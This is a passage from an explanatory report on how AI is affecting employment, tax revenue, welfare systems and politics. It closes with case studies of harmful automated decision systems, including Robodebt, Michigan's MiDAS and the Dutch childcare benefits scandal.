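Young people without degrees are an imperfect comparison group too. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, whose work is less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not the driver. This inference is reasonable, but graduates who cannot find office work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, which would raise unemployment in both groups.

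In March 2026, Anthropic examined unemployment in a different way, measuring workers' exposure to AI partly by what people used Claude for at work and giving more weight to tasks they handed over completely. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their work covered. Anthropic compared the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers with that of the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in its data. The gap had barely changed since late 2022. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have caught a doubling from 3% to 6% but could have missed a rise of less than a point.

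Anthropic found that people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in occupations exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. It noted that slower hiring may not raise measured unemployment in these occupations, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for many first-time jobseekers, and some people stop looking for work.

Anthropic sells the technology it is assessing and has data only on how its own customers use AI. Its finding is not simply corporate reassurance, though, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned of severe job losses. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, although hiring of young workers had weakened (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just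 explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, describes his disagreement with Amodei).

### Evidence from Denmark

Exposure shows which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers have adopted it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) were able to separate exposure from adoption. They worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations that included software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the tools arrived.

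Chatbot use had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. The result held in all 11 occupations and among daily users. But about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% in workplaces without them. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. The new tasks are a small sign of reinstatement, although they arose within existing jobs and so are weaker evidence than new occupations would be.

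Denmark also saw the decline in early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations that worried American researchers. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If chatbots had been directly replacing junior staff, the workplaces that encouraged them should have cut more junior jobs. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

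AI could still have contributed. Employers might delay hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they have adopted it. A workplace without AI might cut staff after losing business to a rival that uses it, and a comparison of the two would miss AI's role in those cuts. The Danish records also stop in 2024, when people mostly used AI to draft text and answer questions. Using later data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline for exposed young workers was steepest in the American states that used Claude most. However, they could not see which firms had adopted AI, and those states may differ in other ways.

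Other research on employers is consistent with the Danish results. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Bick and colleagues (2026) tracked AI adoption by firms in the United States and Europe and found that it had not yet reduced employment. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which firms reported widespread use of generative AI but little effect on their staffing.

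### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

National unemployment and job figures are weak evidence for or against AI job losses, because retirement, immigration and interest rates can move both. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted work had it.

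Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That averages about 5,000 a month in the United States, which has more than 150 million jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above its normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

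Companies can overstate AI's role in layoffs, because investors may prefer a story about new technology to one about weak sales or earlier over-hiring. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) argues that some employers used AI to justify layoffs during a broader slowdown, which also reached seasonal jobs for teenagers that AI hardly affects. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that does none of their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not it replaced the people. These job losses are due to AI spending, but they are not economic displacement unless AI has taken over the work.

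Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to do people's jobs cannot have fallen that much in five months. A few large announcements, or a change in which explanations companies find convenient, could easily cause such a drop.

The count can also be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which tries to include more than announcements, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it does cover the slower hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. In August Goldman still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October it also saw them in finance, telecoms and administrative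 services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

Layoffs and slow hiring also hurt different people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are suffering most from AI-related layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the payroll study, because total employment of experienced workers can keep growing while the minority who are dismissed struggle to recover.

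### What researchers cannot yet see

Each study counts some people and leaves out others, so a hardship can fall between them.

| Study | Latest data | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Full-time jobs at established firms | Freelancers, very small firms |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Graduates who want work and have none | Graduates in worse jobs than they expected |
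| Tucker | Mid-2025 | Jobs and hires by industry and state | Shifts between occupations in one industry |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Pay, hours and hiring, by use of AI | Losses that hit users and non-users alike |

Jobs that employers never create are the hardest to count. A start-up that uses software instead of hiring the twenty clerks it would once have needed dismisses nobody and announces no job cuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that opened or closed during the period, but few firms in their main sample have fewer than ten employees. New businesses that use AI heavily may also employ fewer, more senior people from the start.

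Job statistics show very little of what happens to freelancers. A translator who keeps every client at half the old rate is on no employer's payroll, and household surveys count that translator as employed. For people with regular jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little link between exposure to AI and base pay. Among workers who stayed at the same firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Their figures exclude bonuses, commission, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of income in many exposed professions and which employers can cut without lowering salaries.

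The data also lag behind the technology. None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, and employers usually need months to buy a new system and rearrange work around it. According to Goldman's latest tracker, only 25% of establishments in the US Census Bureau's business survey were using AI, and another 28% expected to within six months. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, something else caused most of the 15% shortfall that young workers already faced in July 2025, and the effects of AI that can do those jobs have only begun to appear in the data.

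## How large could job losses become, and which institutions would they strain?

People who plan pension systems or city budgets cannot wait for better employment data, so they have to use forecasts. Published forecasts range from almost no effect on jobs to the automation of nearly all work within a few years. They differ so much partly because some predict what AI will be able to do and others predict what employers will do with it.

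### Capability and adoption

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly forecasts AI capabilities. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel.

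RAND, an American research institute, has a much lower figure for a similar period. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. Even the median forecast of Erdil, the cautious one in the argument about timelines, falls within those 15 years. If that forecast is right, RAND's estimate is far too low.

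Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI will keep improving quickly but that its effects will arrive slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. A hospital cannot hand diagnosis to a model as soon as the model becomes good at it, because someone must first settle who is liable, connect the model to patient records and retrain the staff. Change could come faster if new firms built around AI, which have nothing to reorganise, take customers from existing ones. That is more plausible for advertising or software than for hospitals, courts and schools, where licences and statutes limit who may do the work.

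Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, treat capability and adoption as separate numbers and multiply them. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the work in the US economy and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Their three scenarios for 2030, published by Anthropic's research institute, look like this:

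| Scenario | Work AI can affect | Share of it done with AI | All work done with AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 11.9% |

If capability reached the extreme level but adoption stayed at the modest level, AI would be involved in 10% of work, less than in the substantial scenario.

In the substantial scenario, AI does about 9% of all work outright and helps people with another 3%, but employment in office, sales and professional occupations falls by only 3.9%, because of the productivity effect and reinstatement. Most of the people who lose these jobs move to other occupations. RAND's figure for displaced hours may likewise overstate the number of jobs lost. But Korinek and colleagues leave out robots and reduced spending by people who lose their jobs, either of which could make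 the losses worse. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

Most economists have expected job losses closer to the mild end. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction). According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, the median economist expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues also asked about a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. The experts expected participation to fall to 55% by 2050 in that scenario, and attributed about half the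 fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

Ten million is a small number for such a capable technology. The economists' reasons were slow adoption, bottlenecks, policy responses and the record of earlier inventions. That record may be a poor guide to AI that can also do the new jobs a technology creates. The survey closed in February 2026, before the advances that led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward. The survey's most useful finding is that experts disagreed less about how fast AI would progress than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better evidence about capability would leave much of the argument unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment calls people who expect displacement over several decades "patient", and they can hold that view without doubting the technology.

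### Why speed matters

Spread over 15 years, RAND's range of losses would average 0.7 to 1 percentage point of working hours a year. Over three years, the same loss would average 3.3 to 5 points a year.

Even the higher figure is small beside ordinary job turnover. In a typical month between 2010 and 2019, according to Korinek and colleagues, 0.84% of workers in office, sales and professional occupations became unemployed, along with 1.84% of other workers. That is roughly 15% of all workers over a year. If every displaced hour belonged to someone who lost a whole job, the slow path would add 5 to 7% to this flow, and the fast path would add between a quarter and a third. (Hours could also fall without layoffs, if employers shortened the working week.)

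High job turnover makes displacement look easier to absorb than it is, because a worker who quits usually leaves a vacancy, while a job taken over by AI has to be replaced by a new one elsewhere. The number of displaced people out of work at any time is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the average number of years they spend searching. In normal times 22% of unemployed people find work each month, so the average search takes about four and a half months. At that rate, the slow path adds less than half a percentage point to unemployment and the fast path adds up to 1.9 points. But searches could take longer when many people are displaced at once, because they compete for the same openings and often need jobs that nobody has created yet. If the average search took a year, the fast path would add as much as 5 points.

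Losses would also be concentrated. If they all fell on a third of the country's jobs, those occupations would shrink by 2 to 3% a year on the slow path and by 10 to 15% a year on the fast path. A career lasts about forty years, so about 2.5% of workers retire each year. On the slow path, employers could therefore make most of the reduction by not replacing retirees. On the fast path, they would have to dismiss people in mid-career. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) similarly note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that in a gradual decline some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields. Gradual change still hurts the young people who would have had those jobs, as American payroll records already suggest.

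### What job loss does to people and places

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had been with their employer for at least six years. Those who left during mass layoffs lost about 25% of their earnings in the long run, or $15,000 a year for someone who had earned $60,000. New employers did not pay for some of the skills and seniority these workers had built up.

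Workers lose much more when they are laid off during high unemployment. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) added up the earnings that men with established jobs lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff. A man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his former earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when he was laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A man earning $60,000 would lose about $84,000 in the first case and $168,000 in the second. If AI displaced people quickly enough to push up unemployment, each of them would probably lose more.

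These studies describe long-serving employees of struggling firms, who have the most to lose. AI's clearest effect so far may be on hiring, so evidence on graduates who enter a weak job market is more relevant. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less, but caught up within ten years, partly by moving to better employers. The effects of AI could last longer, because recessions end, while employers may never bring back entry-level work they have automated.

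Job losses can hurt whole towns too. When Chinese factories began to export at scale, American towns that made furniture, toys or clothing faced sudden competition, while most of the country gained cheaper goods. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets by what their factories produced, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated the total loss from Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

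Many people in the affected places neither moved away nor found other work, though economists had expected them to do one or the other. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment in these places was still lower in 2019, about nine years after import competition had stopped intensifying. In *Places versus People* (2025), they and other collaborators found that jobs did return to many of these places. Those jobs were mostly in services and went mostly to other people, such as young graduates and immigrants, rather than to the former factory workers.

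RAND's slow path would displace work several times faster than the China shock, which eliminated somewhat under 0.2% of American jobs a year. The figures aren't equivalent, because RAND counts hours of work that AI could take over, while the trade studies estimate jobs lost. Geography may also make losses easier to absorb this time, because AI mainly affects office work, which is spread across large, varied cities, whereas furniture towns depended heavily on one industry. *The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) found that well-educated areas replaced many of their lost factory jobs with service jobs, while less-educated manufacturing areas replaced few.

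But the jobs that helped the well-educated areas recover were in management, research and other services, the kind of work AI can now do. The trade shock was also limited to goods that could be shipped, whereas AI might reach one occupation just as people displaced from another have retrained for it. The China shock is therefore good evidence that workers and places adjust slowly, but poor evidence of how far AI's effects would spread or when they would stop.

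### When income moves from wages to profits

In a hypothetical example, a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. A firm replaces a worker paid $100 with AI that costs almost nothing, and keeps the $100 as profit. The government's revenue falls from $30 to $15. For revenue to recover, the AI would have to generate $200 of profit from work that once paid $100, or the worker would have to find another job.

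The United States is heavily exposed to this shift. RAND's researchers say labour taxes supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) puts the share at 84%, but that includes all individual income tax, some of which people pay on dividends and other capital income. High earners also pay higher rates, so losing one lawyer's salary costs the Treasury more than losing several clerks' salaries that add up to the same amount.

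Price and Suresh built four scenarios from two questions: do displaced workers find new jobs, and do the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or does competition push the price down to cost? The hypothetical example shows why both matter. If a new job pays $90, the government would collect the following amounts instead of its original $30:

| | Monopoly price | Price at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds a $90 job | $42 | $27 |
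| Worker finds no job | $15 | $0 |

Price and Suresh's own results are worse than the table's top row. They simulated the replacement of all human labour and a transition in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce. They concluded that the shock to the budget from this transition would be as large as in a recession, even if displaced workers found similar pay. The table probably looks better because it ignores the months when people search for work, pay little tax and spend less. If monopolists own the AI, most of the lost wages become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is cheap for everyone, customers gain, but many firms make little profit. Falling prices also shrink tax receipts without shrinking the government's existing debts.

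The example's gap between 30% and 15% is a simplification. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives top federal rates of 37% on labour income, 21% on corporate income and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. If a company paid out $100 of profit to a shareholder who owed 23.8% on it, the two taxes would take almost $40, compared with $37 from $100 of wages taxed at the top rate. The government usually gets much less, because retirement accounts and charitable endowments own a lot of shares and pay little or no tax on them. Other owners pay no capital gains tax until they sell. The shortfall therefore depends on who owns the companies as well as on tax rates.

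### Could growth pay for it?

If AI makes an economy much richer, tax revenue could rise even while workers' share of income falls. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours rapid adoption, calculates that the labour share would have to fall sharply before tax revenue fell at all. For example, if an economy grows by 4% in a year, including inflation, and its labour share starts at 57%, workers' total pay falls only if the share drops below 54.8%. A fall of more than two points in one year would be extraordinary, since the American labour share fell by only about seven points between 1950 and 2023. But a government needs revenue to grow, because wages, prices and the number of pensioners keep rising.

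Tax revenue could grow even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where labour income in 2030 is 0.5% higher than it would be without AI and capital income is 81% higher. At the hypothetical tax rates of 30% on labour and 15% on capital, a government that would have collected $24 from every $100 of national income without AI would collect about $29 from $133. Revenue would rise by a fifth and national income by a third. RAND's scenarios look so different mainly because AI in them replaces workers without adding nearly as much output. Less productive AI could therefore be worse for public budgets than more productive AI, as it could for wages.

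The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects US federal debt to rise from 101% of national income in 2026 to 175% by 2056. Dynan and colleagues tested the optimistic case over those thirty years and found that debt would end up 39 points lower if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point. According to an interview with Harvard Griffin GSAS, Harvard's graduate school, debt ends up 39 to 49 points lower in all four of the paper's scenarios, including one in which job losses are permanent and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital.

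However, only 2 of the 39 points come from higher revenue relative to national income. About 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than national income. Social Security raises payments to existing retirees in line with prices rather than wages, so retirees' incomes would fall behind workers'. Defence and many public services would also shrink as a share of the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would see this as continuing current policy, because past governments have kept much of this spending roughly stable relative to national income. If future governments do the same, most of the saving disappears.

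Job losses could offset part of what the US government gains from AI-driven growth. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of national income to 2%. They also identify five forces that could together offset more than half of that gain, including income support for displaced workers, higher interest rates and an AI arms race. If AI improves medicine, people will also draw pensions for longer. The think tank Third Way reports a Yale Budget Lab finding that AI could reduce the deficit by 1.6 points, but by only 0.8 once the model includes disruption to jobs. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates that displacement could absorb 15 to 40% of the new revenue. These estimates suggest that growth from AI would probably improve the US government's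 finances without fixing them. They all assume that most people stay in work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that if AI took over nearly all work, the most a government could raise by taxing labour would shrink towards zero as a share of output, and it would have to tax something else.

### Unemployment insurance, pensions and health cover

A national budget can improve while the programmes that displaced people rely on run short of money, because many of these programmes have their own funding. American states pay unemployment benefits out of taxes on employers' payrolls. When layoffs rise, more people claim benefits just as payrolls shrink, and after the 2008 financial crisis more than thirty states had to borrow from the federal government to keep paying. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. In the survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median American adult expected someone displaced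 by AI to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, roughly nine weeks longer than that limit.

Unemployment insurance is designed mainly for layoffs, so it would also give little help to new job seekers if employers respond to AI by hiring less. A graduate who has never had a job has usually paid nothing in and can't claim, and the same is true of most freelancers. Congress could fix some of these gaps, but under the current rules a fall in hiring would mostly not show up in claims.

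Social Security relies on a 12.4% payroll tax. OpenAI has warned that this kind of revenue will decline as AI replaces workers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's annual pay in 2026, so the pension system loses no more when a lawyer earning $400,000 is displaced than when a manager earning $184,500 is. It is therefore less exposed than income tax to the loss of very high salaries, and more exposed to the loss of ordinary office jobs. Altiorem, a library of sustainable-finance research, describes a set of scenarios in which Social Security's reserves run out up to 3.8 years early. This is a rough estimate, and the worst case involves 20% unemployment. Payroll taxes would still fund pensions after the reserves ran out, but the law would require cuts unless Congress found other money.

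The biggest immediate risk for Americans who lose their jobs is losing health insurance. More than 150 million people are insured through their own or a relative's employer. Someone who loses a job can usually keep the plan for up to 18 months by paying the full premium, which averaged about $27,000 for a family in 2025. Otherwise, they can buy a policy, sometimes with a subsidy, or enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, if they qualify. In each case, the family or the government pays a cost that the employer used to cover.

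The same job losses would affect Britain differently. The National Health Service treats people whether or not they work, and general taxation pays for most of it. Income tax and national insurance, the British payroll tax, supplied 42% of government tax revenue in 2024/25, compared with 84% in the United States, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The American figure covers only federal taxes and leaves out the sales and property taxes that states and cities collect, so the real gap is smaller, though still large. Much of it comes from value-added tax, a tax on consumption that Britain and many other rich countries have and the US federal government does not, as Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* points out. People who live on dividends, savings or benefits still pay this tax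 when they shop.

Britain has weaknesses that America lacks. Most leading AI companies are American, and Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* warns that governments lose the right to tax AI profits that go to companies based abroad. If a London law firm replaces junior staff with an American model, some of the money it spent on British wages becomes profit for an American company. In most years since 2012, Britain has also raised its state pension by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Pensioners therefore share in growth, so Britain loses much of the saving that Dynan and colleagues found in the American budget.

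Ben Ansell, an Oxford political scientist, has seen how hard British taxes are to change. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (2026), he recalls writing a paper on the tax system that proposed a small extra tax on the wealthiest pensioners who still work. The proposal drew front-page attacks and angry letters, while the much larger ideas about what to do if AI erodes the tax base got little notice.

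### Local budgets and votes

Cities and states have less room to run deficits than national governments, because rules generally require them to balance their operating budgets. When revenue falls, they have to raise taxes or cut services while their residents need more help. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found this pattern in American areas hit by competition from Chinese imports. House prices and business activity declined, property and sales taxes brought in less, and local governments cut spending on services. Federal and state aid made up only part of the shortfall.

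AI could put the same pressure on richer places. In the New York City Comptroller's worst case, as the newsletter writer ranbeer reports, the city has 259,000 fewer private-sector jobs by 2030 and tax revenue billions of dollars below the baseline. New York taxes its residents' incomes, so it loses money directly when a bank lays off analysts who live there. Trelleborg, the Swedish town that automated its benefit decisions, faces a similar risk, since Swedish municipalities raise most of their money from local income tax and also pay for social assistance themselves. Sweden reduces this risk by transferring money from richer municipalities to poorer ones, but that works less well when most of them are in trouble than when only one is.

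People have changed how they vote after local job losses. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) found that American areas more exposed to Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates and elected more ideologically extreme members of Congress. Conservative Republicans gained in mostly white districts, while liberal Democrats gained in districts where minorities formed the majority. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western European workers whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right.

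*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) estimates that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the preceding years. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so even a small influence on voters could have changed the result. The estimate is therefore better evidence that automation moved some votes than that it decided the election.

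Cuts to public services can also have political effects. Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, found that support for the UK Independence Party grew most in the areas where the British government's benefit cuts after 2010 were deepest. A government that cuts benefits because job losses have shrunk its tax base could therefore lose support over the cuts as well as the job losses.

Nobody can yet tell which parties would gain from AI job losses. The voters in the earlier studies were often factory workers in struggling towns, but the people most exposed to AI include graduates in prosperous cities. These graduates tend to vote differently and have more money and political contacts. They might demand protection for their professions, higher taxes on AI companies or a slower rollout. Many of them would still have jobs to protect, so they could begin to organise long before unemployment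 rose.

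## Which consequential decisions already depend on AI, and what has gone wrong?

Large job losses from AI are still a forecast, but employers, lenders, insurers, welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and armies already use software in decisions that seriously affect people. Some of this software gives advice to a person who then decides, some ranks people for someone else to choose from, and some makes the decision automatically.

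### What the software does in each field

Hiring software mostly ranks applicants. Employers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 through Workday, an American company whose software manages recruitment, and made about 27 million offers, according to court testimony reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). With about 13 applications for every offer, recruiters have good reason to let a program sort them. The ranking can amount to a decision. If 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, the other 450 people are rejected without the recruiter reading their applications.

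Lending is the most automated field. Upstart, an American online lending platform, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans went through without human involvement. Police usually use software for advice. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, but officers decide whether to stop someone the software matches to a watchlist. Many American judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and they may ignore it. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by early 2025, most of which help doctors read scans. Welfare software ranges from fraud scores that a caseworker checks to programs like Trelleborg's, which approve or refuse applications outright.

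In health insurance, it is often unclear whether software advises or decides. Of the 93 health insurers that American state insurance regulators surveyed in 2025, 84% used AI or machine learning. In a Minnesota lawsuit, the families of two patients who died allege that nH Predict, a program UnitedHealth uses, overrode doctors' decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The program estimates how long older patients will need nursing care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

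A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, according to testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The refusal rate for nursing homes rose ninefold. The first figure is weak evidence against nH Predict because it includes rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth does not use the program (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The nursing-home figure is stronger evidence, although stricter instructions to doctors could also raise refusals. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the program to replace doctors' judgement, but not the source code. The case will not be ready for trial until about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

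### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare. It covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Recipients had reported their earnings to the welfare agency every fortnight, while the tax office had only annual totals. The software divided each annual total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which draws on an expert report for the official inquiry, explains that this assumed stable earnings all year, which students and casual workers often don't have.

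Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculate a debt.

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. Under Robodebt the agency could start 20,000 cases in a week, because it left recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips that were several years old. Some could not reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Staff were supposed to exempt or help vulnerable people, but the markers that identified these people in their files often lapsed.

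The Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report. It pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

Newspapers were reporting the error by the end of 2016, and a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using the method until November 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, as the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that the prime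 minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that from October 2013 compared claimants' records with employers' to look for signs of fraud. If an employer had reported pay by the quarter, the software spread it evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. It then posted questions to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and treated a lack of reply as evidence of fraud. The state could seize wages and tax refunds and add fines of up to four times the disputed sum. It later acknowledged failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

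Lawyers for unemployed people in Michigan noticed a surge of weak fraud cases, and a lawsuit followed in 2015. The state's automated system had made about 22,000 fraud findings that no person reviewed, and 93% of them were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The article also reports that the system searched claims dating back to 2007. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused in total (Michigan Public, 2022), so staff must have let through many false accusations as well.

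A 2017 settlement required the agency to notify people of an accusation and give them time to respond (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). The state returned the money it had taken but fought for years against paying damages. It then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, and a court approved the deal in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The payments average roughly $6,700 per person before legal fees and cover fewer than one in ten of those accused.

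Robodebt and MiDAS were simple rule-based automation, like Trelleborg's program, so they are poor evidence of how often a modern AI system would be wrong. A system that could read payslips might well have noticed that the student had stopped work. But the two schemes do show how agencies behave once accusing people takes almost no work, and better software would not necessarily change that. Australian officials had legal advice in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, and a more capable system told to average incomes would have produced the same debts. Modern AI could also make errors harder to trace, because a model with millions of learned parameters has no single line to correct, whereas anyone who saw Robodebt's formula could explain what was wrong with it.

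### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority scored childcare benefit applications with a system that learned from data. The system estimated how likely each application was to be incorrect and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Applications with high scores went to an official for review, but the official was not told why the score was high and so had little basis for overriding the system.

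The authority suspended the benefits of parents it suspected and investigated them. Under the law as officials and courts then read it, a parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, might have to repay the benefit for the whole year, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

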